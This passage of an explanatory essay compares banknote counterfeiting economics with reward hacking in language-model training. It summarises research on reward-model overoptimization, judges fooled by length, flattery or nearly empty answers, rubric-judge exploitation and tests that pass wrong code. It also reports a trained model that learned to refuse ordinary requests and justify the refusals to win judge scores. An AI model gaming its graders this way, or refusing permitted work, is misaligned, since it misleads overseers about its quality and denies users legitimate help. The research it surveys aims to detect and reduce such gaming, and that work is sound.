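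Some biologists believe that certain signals, which they call *index signals*, cannot be faked. Their examples include the calls of toads and stags, because anatomy is supposed to tie the sound to the size of the animal's body. In the condition above, *c*fake would be infinite. Nur and Hasson argued instead that weak stags don't fake a strong roar because it would cost them too much, and other researchers think that neither theory nor experiment can tell an index signal from one with a cost gap. Penn and Számadó recommend calling such a signal a "putative" index until someone demonstrates the constraint. That seems a good rule for banknotes too, since people have usually called them "impossible to copy" only because nobody had yet found a cheap way to do it.

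An impressive signal can also be dishonest. In the model from *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, both honest and dishonest signals evolved to exaggerated sizes, although the honest ones, which also served as weapons, were larger.

### Leaf prints, green ink and heavy presses

In the 1730s, Benjamin Franklin, who printed money for several American colonies, found a feature that was much harder to fake than to make. He worked out how to transfer the veins of a real leaf to a printing surface and put the pattern on the back of his notes. The leaf supplied the fine detail with almost no work from Franklin, but a forger had to copy it by hand. Using another leaf wouldn't help, because its veins would be different. *Multiscale analysis of Benjamin Franklin's innovations in American paper money* (Manukyan, Yeghishyan and colleagues, 2023) describes the pattern as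 nearly impossible for counterfeiters to copy.

Researchers examined more than 600 notes printed between 1709 and 1790 and found several differences between those from Franklin's network of printers and the rest. Only the network's paper contained blue fibers. All the network notes they tested from after 1754 also contained flakes of muscovite, a shiny mineral, and the flakes got larger over the years. A fake New Jersey note dated 1764 had no muscovite. The network made its black ink with graphite, whereas the counterfeiters and most legitimate printers outside the network used a pigment made from burned bones.

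It is less certain that Franklin meant all of this as protection. Manukyan and colleagues think he may have first added muscovite to strengthen the paper and then noticed that the flakes caught the light. They identified the bone pigment by its calcium and phosphorus, which no colonial shopkeeper could have measured, but *Modern microscopy discovers early money security measures* (Sieben, 2023) reports that Franklin's ink was also darker and gave crisper print. This kind of evidence is also limited because a collection can label a note as counterfeit only if somebody recognized it, so the best fakes of the period may be among the genuine notes.

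Franklin also misspelled certain words on purpose, differently for each denomination, to expose notes whose value someone had altered. This feature costs no more to fake than to make, because a forger who notices the misspelling can copy it for nothing.

During the War of Independence, the rebel government put Franklin's security features on its own paper money, mostly on notes worth more than eight dollars, where a fake would do more harm. The features had worked against private forgers, but the British military had a much bigger budget. It also wanted to ruin the currency, so a fake note was worth more to the British than the goods the note could buy. They began importing the materials they needed to make fakes. In 1779 an American naval officer reported that a captured British ship was carrying type and "paper with silk and glass in it". Manukyan and colleagues blame the flood of British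 fakes for the hyperinflation that followed.

In the next century, cameras could reproduce the design of a note, but only in black and white. The National Research Council recounts that the federal government started printing notes with green ink in 1861, which cost it little and made cameras much less useful to forgers. The government began using watermarked paper with bands of blue fibers in 1869, and replaced the watermark with lines of colored silk ten years later.

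Better features only partly explain why counterfeiting declined after the Civil War. By one estimate, about a third of the paper money in circulation in 1863 was fake, when some 1,600 banks could issue notes of their own design. Congress created a single national currency that year, but counterfeiting continued much as before. The National Research Council attributes much of the decline to the Secret Service, founded in 1865, and to the fact that a few forgers caused most of the problem. These forgers needed special skills and equipment, which investigators could trace.

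*Intaglio* printing is much of the reason modern banknotes cost more to fake than to make. *Currency Design in the United States and Abroad* (Anderson and Williams, 2007) explains that the printer presses paper very hard against an engraved plate filled with thick ink. This leaves raised lines that people can feel and that flat printing methods can't reproduce.

The press costs a forger no more than it costs a government, but the government prints many more notes with it. Suppose that a press and its plates cost $5 million. The United States was printing 7 to 9 billion notes a year in the early 1990s, so even a hundred such presses would add only a few cents to the cost of each note in the first year. A forger who passes 20,000 fake $100 notes would have spent $250 on each, more than twice its face value. Printing more wouldn't help, because every attempt to pass a note risks discovery.

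Security features that are expensive to fake protect banknotes least against another government. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, describe the supernote, a fake $100 bill that they say North Korea printed by intaglio on bleached $1 notes. They call it the best counterfeit ever made and say banks cannot detect it.

### Color copiers and color notes

Office equipment removed much of the cost gap for everyone else. When the National Research Council studied the problem in 1993, color copiers and printers still accounted for few counterfeits, but their number had doubled every year for three years. The council pointed out that this reversed the threat after the Civil War, when the Secret Service faced a few specialists with traceable equipment. The Secret Service would now face many casual counterfeiters with machines anyone could buy.

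Quercioli and Smith measured what happened next, mostly from Secret Service records. They distinguish *passed* notes, which got into circulation and cost somebody money, from *seized* notes, which the authorities confiscated before they circulated. The table gives the share of passed fakes made digitally, excluding Colombian counterfeits.

| Year | Fake $20 notes made digitally | Fake $100 notes made digitally |
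|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 13.9% | 12.1% |
| 1996 | 29.5% | 15.4% |
| 1997 | 64.2% | 34.8% |
| 1998 | 88.2% | 53.1% |
| 2000 | 92.6% | 60.8% |
| 2004 | 98.5% | 55.2% |

In three years, digital printing went from a minor method of faking the $20 bill to the usual one. It never came to dominate fake $100 bills in the same way, probably because people look harder at a $100 bill and are more likely to catch a cheap copy.

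These are shares, and the public's total losses grew much less. The value of passed fakes per dollar in circulation rose by about a third from 1990 to 2007. The share of counterfeit money that the authorities seized before anyone spent it changed far more, falling from about 90 percent in 1970–1985 to about 20 percent in 2000–2007. Thousands of people with inkjet printers are presumably harder to raid than a few printing shops with stacks of finished notes.

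Canada had earlier shown how much a new feature can do when it replaced its notes with multicolored ones, one denomination at a time, between 1970 and 1976.

| Note | Color version introduced | Peak year for passed fakes | Fall in passed fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | June 1970 | 1970 | 99% |
| $10 | November 1971 | 1971 | 99% |
| $5 | December 1972 | 1973 | 99% |
| $50 | May 1975 | 1975 | 98% |
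| $100 | May 1976 | 1976 | 93% |

A fall measured from the worst year looks steeper than one measured from a typical year. Still, the timing is good evidence that the new notes caused the fall. Counterfeiting of each denomination peaked at about the time its color version appeared. These dates were up to six years apart, and a general decline in crime would not have followed the printing schedule so closely.

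Color made forging more expensive because it required printing technology that was rare at the time. It also made checking easier, since anyone could see at a glance that a note was the wrong color. But Quercioli and Smith say the new notes nearly stopped counterfeiting, but only "temporarily". By 2004, according to Anderson and Williams, press reports were calling counterfeiting of Canada's older designs "dangerous", with 4.7 fakes per 10,000 notes examined. The rate fell to 2.2 in the first eight months of 2006, after another redesign.

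Anderson and Williams conclude that central banks have to keep changing their notes. How much more a note costs to fake than to make depends on the price of equipment, and for seventy years after 1929 that equipment got cheaper while the basic look of US notes stayed much the same.

### Better fakes and closer looks

According to the National Research Council, a fake only has to be good enough to pass once, so a forger doesn't have to reproduce a feature perfectly. The effort needed to fake a feature therefore depends partly on how carefully people look at it, and people look more carefully when they have more to lose.

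Quercioli and Smith built a model around this. Forgers choose the quality of their fakes, and better fakes cost more. Recipients choose how much effort to spend on checking. The chance *v* that a recipient catches a fake rises with effort and falls with quality, and doubling both leaves it unchanged. A forger's profit is

(number of notes made) × (share that pass) × (face value) − (cost of quality) − (expected punishment)

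A recipient loses money only if they accept a fake note without noticing and the next person catches it. Recipients weigh that risk against the trouble of checking every note.

If people checked $10 and $100 notes equally, faking the $100 note would be far more profitable, and new forgers would start doing it. As fakes became more common, recipients would check more carefully, until forging $100 notes was barely profitable. Closer checking would catch the crude fakes first, so forgers would gain more from improving quality and would spend more on it. Recipients' checking effort and the quality of the fakes both end up higher for the $100 note, but effort rises proportionally faster, so recipients catch a larger share of the fakes.

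The next table applies the model with invented values. Each forger makes two notes and faces an expected punishment worth $10. Quality *q* costs *q*², and catching a share *v* of fakes takes effort *qv*². The units of quality and effort are arbitrary.

| Face value | Quality of fakes | Effort of recipients | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 40% |
| $20 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 60% |
| $50 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 72% |
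| $100 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 76% |

With these values nobody forges notes of $5 or less, because even if both fakes passed, they would bring in no more than the $10 punishment.

Quercioli and Smith's data show the same pattern. About 67 percent of known fake $5 notes entered circulation before anyone caught them, compared with about 36 percent of fake $100s. In the model, competition leaves forgers with no profit, so these shares can also be used to estimate the cost of making a fake, including the risk of punishment, at about $3.37 for a $5 and $35.70 for a $100.

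Commercial banks send worn and surplus notes to the Federal Reserve Banks, whose machines find fakes that everybody else has missed. The share of each denomination's passed fakes found this way fell steadily from the $1 to the $50, even though low-value fakes are the worst made. People apparently accept bad $5 notes because they hardly look at them. The share rose again at the $100, perhaps because bank tellers miss more of the best fakes.

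The model explains the digital years less convincingly. It predicts that forgers will raise quality when production gets cheaper, yet Quercioli and Smith describe digital notes as lower in quality. Both can be true only if the earlier small-note fakes were even worse.

AI developers face a choice like the recipient's when they decide how much to spend on checking each answer. A cashier who sees few fakes can safely check less carefully, because inactive forgers do no harm. But a training procedure keeps sampling answers however strict the checker is, so it will exploit a lax checker as soon as it samples an error that passes.

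### What a feature costs a trained model

For a language model in training, the difficulty of a behavior is the amount of search or training the optimizer needs to reach it. The behavior's initial rarity is a rough measure of this. If a model gives a certain kind of answer with probability *p*, the training procedure has to sample about 1/*p* answers before it finds one to reward. Making the model always answer that way takes a KL divergence of ln(1/*p*) from the original model. This is 0.7 for a behavior that already appears half the time and 13.8 for one that appears once in a million answers.

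A fluent, confident tone is very easy to fake, and so is extra length. Models learn to write from enormous amounts of human text, and they write smoothly whether or not they have the right answer. If a reward model gives higher scores for tone, a wrong answer can get them as easily as a right one.

Suppose a model answers a hard question 10,000 times and is right 200 times. One checker accepts any answer that sounds confident, and 90 percent of the correct answers and 70 percent of the wrong ones do. Another accepts only answers with a full derivation in which a program can confirm every step. Of the correct answers, 60 percent have such a derivation. So do 0.1 percent of the wrong ones, perhaps because the model misread the question and correctly solved a different problem.

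| Feature checked | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Hacked share | KL cost of always giving such a correct answer | KL cost of always giving such a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 180 | 6,860 | 97% | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Confirmed derivation | 120 | 10 | 8% | 4.4 | 6.9 |

When an answer must include the derivation, a wrong answer takes 2.5 more units of effort to produce than a correct one. When it must sound confident instead, a wrong answer takes far less effort than a correct one.

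A model in training differs from Spence's applicants, who have their abilities before they decide whether to study, and from a central bank, which already has the authority to issue money. The model often still has to find the correct answer, and that work adds to the effort of answering honestly. Even if a feature is easier to produce with the correct answer than without it, faking the feature can take much less work than finding the answer.

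The same feature can therefore work on easy questions and fail on hard ones. If the model in the example were right 80 percent of the time, the check for confidence would accept 7,200 correct answers and 1,400 wrong ones, so the hacked share would be 16 percent instead of 97.

A penalty on KL divergence discourages rare behavior, but it doesn't make a correct answer easier to produce than a fake that passes the checker. If the penalty has strength β and every accepted answer earns a reward of 1, ideal training makes each accepted answer e^(1/β) times more likely relative to each rejected one. With β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, and it applies equally to correct answers and accepted errors, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Real training can do worse when shortcuts carry over between questions.

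A government's printing presses protect its currency because a forger has to recover the cost of a press from a limited number of fakes, since each one is risky to spend. This protection disappears when a shortcut can be reused. Once a model has learned a trick that satisfies the checker, it can use it in any number of answers with almost no extra computation, so even a trick that took a great deal of training to find becomes as easy to use as a confident tone.

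### Giving a manipulable feature less weight

When every available feature is somewhat easy to fake, a designer can reduce the gain from faking by making the score depend less on those features. Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out how much less in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Their examples include websites that add keywords to rise in search rankings and borrowers who open or close accounts to improve their credit scores.

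Write *t* for an item's true quality and *x* for the feature that the designer sees. Without any incentive to manipulate it, *x* would equal *t*. The designer sets a score of *wx* plus a constant, where *w* is the weight on the feature, and wants the score to be as close as possible to *t*. People respond by raising the feature to

*x* = *t* + *mwg*

Here *m* is how easy the feature is to manipulate in general, and *g* is how good a particular person is at manipulating it. A larger weight leads to more manipulation.

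The damage comes from differences in *g*, the skill at gaming. If everyone inflated the feature equally, the designer could subtract the same amount from every score. In Spence's model, people differ only in ability, and better applicants always find the signal easier to acquire, so the employer can work out each applicant's ability exactly. When people also differ in gaming skill, a website with a high *x* may be excellent, or its owner may be clever with keywords.

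A naive designer studies data from before the scoring rule existed, finds that *x* matches *t* perfectly, and sets the weight at 1. Once people respond to the rule, the match is no longer perfect. A more careful designer collects new data, re-estimates the weight, and repeats this until the weight fits the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is lower still, though above zero.

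A small enough reduction in a feature's weight, starting from the value that best fits the data, always does more good than harm. The fit worsens only a tiny amount because it was at its best. Manipulation falls right away, which makes the feature more informative.

When *t* and *g* are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, the formulas simplify so that the re-estimated weight solves *w* + *m*²*w*³ = 1 and the best weight solves *w* + 2*m*²*w*³ = 1. In the table, the error is the average squared difference between the score and true quality, with the constant chosen to minimize it.

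| Ease of manipulation, *m* | Re-estimated weight | Error | Best weight | Error | Error with the naive weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 100 |

Ignoring the feature completely gives an error of 1. The naive weight does no better in the top row and far worse in the others, so most of the benefit comes from noticing that people respond at all. Switching from the re-estimated weight to the best one reduces the error only modestly in these examples.

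The best weight is also hard to stick to. With *m* = 1 and the weight at 0.59, a designer looking at new data would want to raise it to 0.74, because people now manipulate the feature less. A designer who keeps adjusting to the data ends up back at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik therefore say the designer must *commit* to using less of the information than seems sensible afterward. A dominant search engine may be able to do this, but a bank in a competitive market probably can't, because rivals that make full use of credit scores would have an advantage over it.

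The advice depends on manipulation having no value in itself. The result can reverse if the designer values the skill that manipulation requires. For example, if students raise their test scores by learning something useful, putting more weight on the test may be better.

Frankel and Kartik were writing about people, but in a simple case their equation also describes a language model trained with a KL penalty with coefficient β. Suppose the length of a model's answers to a question is normally distributed with variance *s*². Raising the average length by *d* produces a KL divergence of *d*²/(2*s*²). If the reward gives weight *w* to length, training raises the average by *ws*²/β. This is their equation with 1/β as the ease of manipulation and *s*² as the skill at gaming. Length is easiest to inflate on open-ended questions, where the model's answers already vary a lot in length, and hardest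 on questions that it almost always answers in one line.

A reward model fitted to human comparisons made before training has the naive weight. Developers can refit it to answers from the trained model, and Frankel and Kartik's result suggests going somewhat lower than the refitted weight. Developers may find it easier than a bank would to stick to this lower weight, since they already freeze the reward model during training. But a lower weight helps only if the penalty, β, is strong enough. As β shrinks, even a small weight makes answers much longer, and Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight falls toward zero as a feature becomes easier to manipulate.

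## Reward models and AI judges that score style

Designers have to know which feature can be manipulated before they can give it less weight. The inventor of the iodine pen chose to test for starch, but nobody chooses which features a reward model tests for. In training, the model learns whichever features predict people's choices between pairs of answers.

Suppose the better answer in every training pair contains more relevant facts, and each extra fact adds about 50 words. One reward model gives a point per fact, and another gives a point per 50 words. Both rank every pair the same way, so nothing in the data favors the first. Their rankings differ only for answers unlike those in the data, such as one with 300 extra words and no extra facts. If padding is easier than finding facts, an optimizer trained against the second model will produce many answers like that.

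### What the comparisons contain

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for correlations between style and human preference in 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model whose only input was the layout would best fit the first figure by giving every list a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points, even when the list adds nothing.

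The researchers tested one feature at a time. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite them again without the exaggeration, so that both versions had been rewritten by the model. They made 100 pairs each for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and three people judged every pair. The reward models and AI judges they tested preferred the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time and the longer one 60.1 percent of the time. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice.

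Reward models are sometimes right to favor a style. They disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of the list pairs, because people liked the lists too, but they disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, exaggerating a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with the reward models' choices (0.36).

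Models can pick up even more trivial preferences. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs among the features that affect scores. A more serious case is confidence, which reward models treat as a sign of quality, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

### Human raters with little time

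Some of these preferences come from the raters who compare answers. Wang and colleagues note that raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Raters may also prefer answers that affirm their own views.

Here is an invented example of how padding can persuade a careful rater who is short of time. An answer makes ten claims, two of them false, and the rater has time to look up three at random. The chance that all three are true is

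(8 × 7 × 6) / (10 × 9 × 8) = 47 percent

Adding twenty true but trivial claims corrects neither error and makes the answer take longer to read, but it raises the chance that the rater misses both errors to 81 percent. The answer is now much more likely to look flawless.

Vagueness can similarly help an answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements escape criticism because they are harder to prove wrong. In their experiment on flattery, human judges chose the flattering version of an answer about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

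Raters, like cashiers, have a few seconds for each check and a queue to get through. But in Quercioli and Smith's model of counterfeiting, people check a $100 note more carefully than a $5 note because they would lose more by accepting a fake. A rater who approves a wrong answer usually loses nothing, so raters have no similar incentive to be more careful as answers get more deceptive. A rater's mistake also spreads further than a cashier's, because a reward model can repeat it in every score it gives.

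### The overoptimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of what happens when a model trains against such a grader. Measuring true quality at every stage would have taken too many human judgments, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimized against a small model and tracked the gold model's score.

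They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the small model's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: *d*(α − β*d*)
reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

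where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. In both formulas α represents the early gain, and β the damage that builds up with distance. Best-of-n peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gets back to the start at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, for best-of-*n*, whose KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

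| Answers sampled, *n* | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

In this example nearly all of the gain comes from the first 150 answers, and sampling 60,000 does a little harm. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the result for 60,000.

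Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. When the model being trained against the reward model was larger, it gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

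Developers can also train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula described these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. So the problem doesn't depend on having a separate grader.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much additional comparisons help. In their mathematical model, the true gain can be no larger than

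σ × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true quality, and *p* the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the ceiling. More data raises it very slowly. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37 percent.

Their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, fit this pattern closely. For the smallest reward model, peak quality grew as the square root of log *M*, although log *M* fit almost as well. The experiments tested ways of selecting and reweighting sampled answers, not full training runs.

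### Removing a known bias

More comparisons of the same kind may do little to separate style from quality, so some researchers add comparisons designed to do that. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated style was labeled worse.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the human majority | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Average gap between how often models and people prefer the exaggerated version | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |

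The retraining halved the gap in overall preferences, but the models still disagreed with people on nearly a third of the pairs. They did about as well as before on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

A length correction can also raise the correlation between an answer's length and its score when applied to a different kind of data from the data used to build it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that this correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for one reward model and didn't change significantly in two other cases.

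*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing one bias redirects optimization pressure toward others. It cites an experiment in which a model trained to exploit only length or only flattery ended up doing more of both. In the 2024 work on direct training, a length correction did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Deciding what a correction should remove is also hard, because some questions need long answers and some conclusions should be stated confidently. *BiasReducer* (2026) counts length as a fault only when an answer is substantially longer than the request warrants, and confidence only when it goes beyond the evidence. This is a better target than a word count, but a grader must understand the question and the evidence to apply it. A grader that could do that reliably would have less need to rely on style.

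### Judges that accept nearly empty answers

An AI judge can accept answers that solve nothing, even when it has a reference solution to compare them with. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the model had learned to write only a few stock opening words. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

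They then tried ten nearly empty answers on a range of judges. Here are the acceptance rates on one of their five question sets.

| Judge | Average over the ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Size didn't guarantee resistance. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted far more of these answers than its 7-billion-parameter relative.

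This flaw was fairly easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A judge trained without the fragments accepted a blank answer on another question set 11.5 percent of the time, and adding them reduced this to 0.1 percent. Acceptance of one stock opening fell from 10.9 to 2.0 percent. The repaired judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. This repair was much simpler than deciding how much detail an answer needs, because the correct label for the fragments was never in doubt.

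Whether training finds such a flaw also depends on the model being trained. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a model gave each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the kind with the highest product took over first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right kind in only 6. Egashira and colleagues had found a similar product in their experiments with trigger words.

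Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns, though. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers showed them, and runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The planted patterns took over only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same question, so a reward that only one answer in eight receives has seven times the effect of one that seven in eight receive. On a hard problem, an empty answer may be the only one that passes, which gives its reward this larger effect.

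### Grading with a rubric

AI judges that use rubrics can still reward style, even though a rubric replaces a general impression with specific questions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names flattery, self-praise and verbosity as typical exploits of such judges.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The judge decided which rubric items an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of those items. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect training.

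Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited items that all three panel members rejected.

| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
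| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two thirds of the model's new credits because it found that the answers lacked the credited content. The panel's score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept rising. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase in rejected credits, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

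The same difference appeared on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with physician-written rubrics. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited items and used AI models to sort them by cause. There were three main kinds of error, all about equally common:

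- In 36.0 percent of cases, the item asked for several things and the judge accepted some of them. An answer might name a drug's side effects but not say which need urgent care.
- In 34.6 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without the explanation that the item required.
- In 29.4 percent, the answer was about the right topic but made a different or less precise claim.

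The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The model apparently gained more from the kinds of mistakes the judges already made, without finding new ones.

The researchers also found a way to tell, without asking the panel, when training had stopped helping. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. In all four runs, the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score did not show when training had stopped helping.

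### Would stronger judges be enough?

These results support the reply that style bias is mostly a problem with weak judges. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that less capable judges may accept very long wrong answers. With the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues saw far fewer errors, and the share of errors did not grow. The remaining 15 to 28 percent may still overstate the problem. When they compared the graders with human experts on other answers, the strong judge did about as well as the panel members, so some of the rejected credits may be the panel's mistakes. But GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as both training judges, and any error it shares with them would not be counted.

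The rubrics themselves also had a problem, which the strong judge did not solve. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the one that had received medical training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it did not.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
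|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 percent of the weight in the rubrics was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors or other faults. Suppose a rubric gives nine points for nine facts and one for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer with four of the facts scores 5 out of 10, while a long answer with seven of them and two false statements scores 7, even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly. In the experiment, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose too.

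Listing what a good answer includes is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong, so rubrics may tend to cover the first more fully. The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is only correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once. A better judge helped here too. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one in medicine, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science.

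It is also difficult to tell which judge will be better for training a model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing to imitate a larger reference judge, which had learned from votes on Reddit stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak score from the reference judge.

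In one pair, the model trained by the immediate judge peaked at 961 on a chess-style rating scale, while the model trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and the reference judge also answered immediately, so it may have favored the model trained by the same kind of judge. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were already larger than the model they were training. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar reversal with two related judges of mathematics. On hard problems, training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate one in only one run.

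*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. In the initial results, every model trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up scoring high with that judge and poorly with the reference judge. Using larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. When the judges had learned to reason from the reference judge's own reasoning, the models' scores from the reference judge kept rising too.

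When the researchers read the answers, they found that the highest-scoring model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text that presented the refusal as correct. It used this strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. Changing the reference judge's instructions to warn against the strategy didn't work. The model also scored 89.6 percent on the creative writing part of a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5.

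## Tests and answer checkers that pass wrong work

Developers like automated checks partly because padding and flattery don't help a program pass its tests. But these checks also verify surface features. A test suite covers only a few of the inputs a program will receive in use, and an answer checker doesn't check how the model reached its answer.

Suppose a faulty program gives the wrong output on a fraction *f* of all inputs. If testers pick *k* inputs at random, the chance that the program passes every test is

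(1 − *f*)^*k*

If test inputs are chosen at random, a program that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs passes three tests 73 percent of the time, but passes 105 tests about once in 64,000 tries. A program that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs still passes 105 tests 35 percent of the time. In practice, testers write tests for the cases they think of, and adding more of these tests won't catch a mistake in a case that nobody thought of.

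SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, shows how little a checker may test. Each task gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and asks it to write a *patch*, a code change meant to fix the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files the original developers changed when they fixed that bug. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks something that the project's other tests cover. Checkers can also have plainer defects. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) mentions verifiers that treat whatever a program prints as evidence that it works.

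A cashier who checks only a banknote's thread and watermark will accept a forgery that gets everything else wrong. Tests that check only part of a program's behavior can pass wrong code in the same way. They can also be gamed in ways the cashier's check can't, because a program can detect a test and behave differently everywhere else, and in many coding setups the model can edit the tests.

### Labels instead of rules

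Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied an answer checker that seems sound. The model is told facts about a set of trains, such as the color of each car, and whether each train goes east or west. It must then write a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", in a formal language that a computer can run. Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the checker tests the model's rule on the trains instead of comparing it with a stored answer. It accepts the rule if it gives the right direction for every train.

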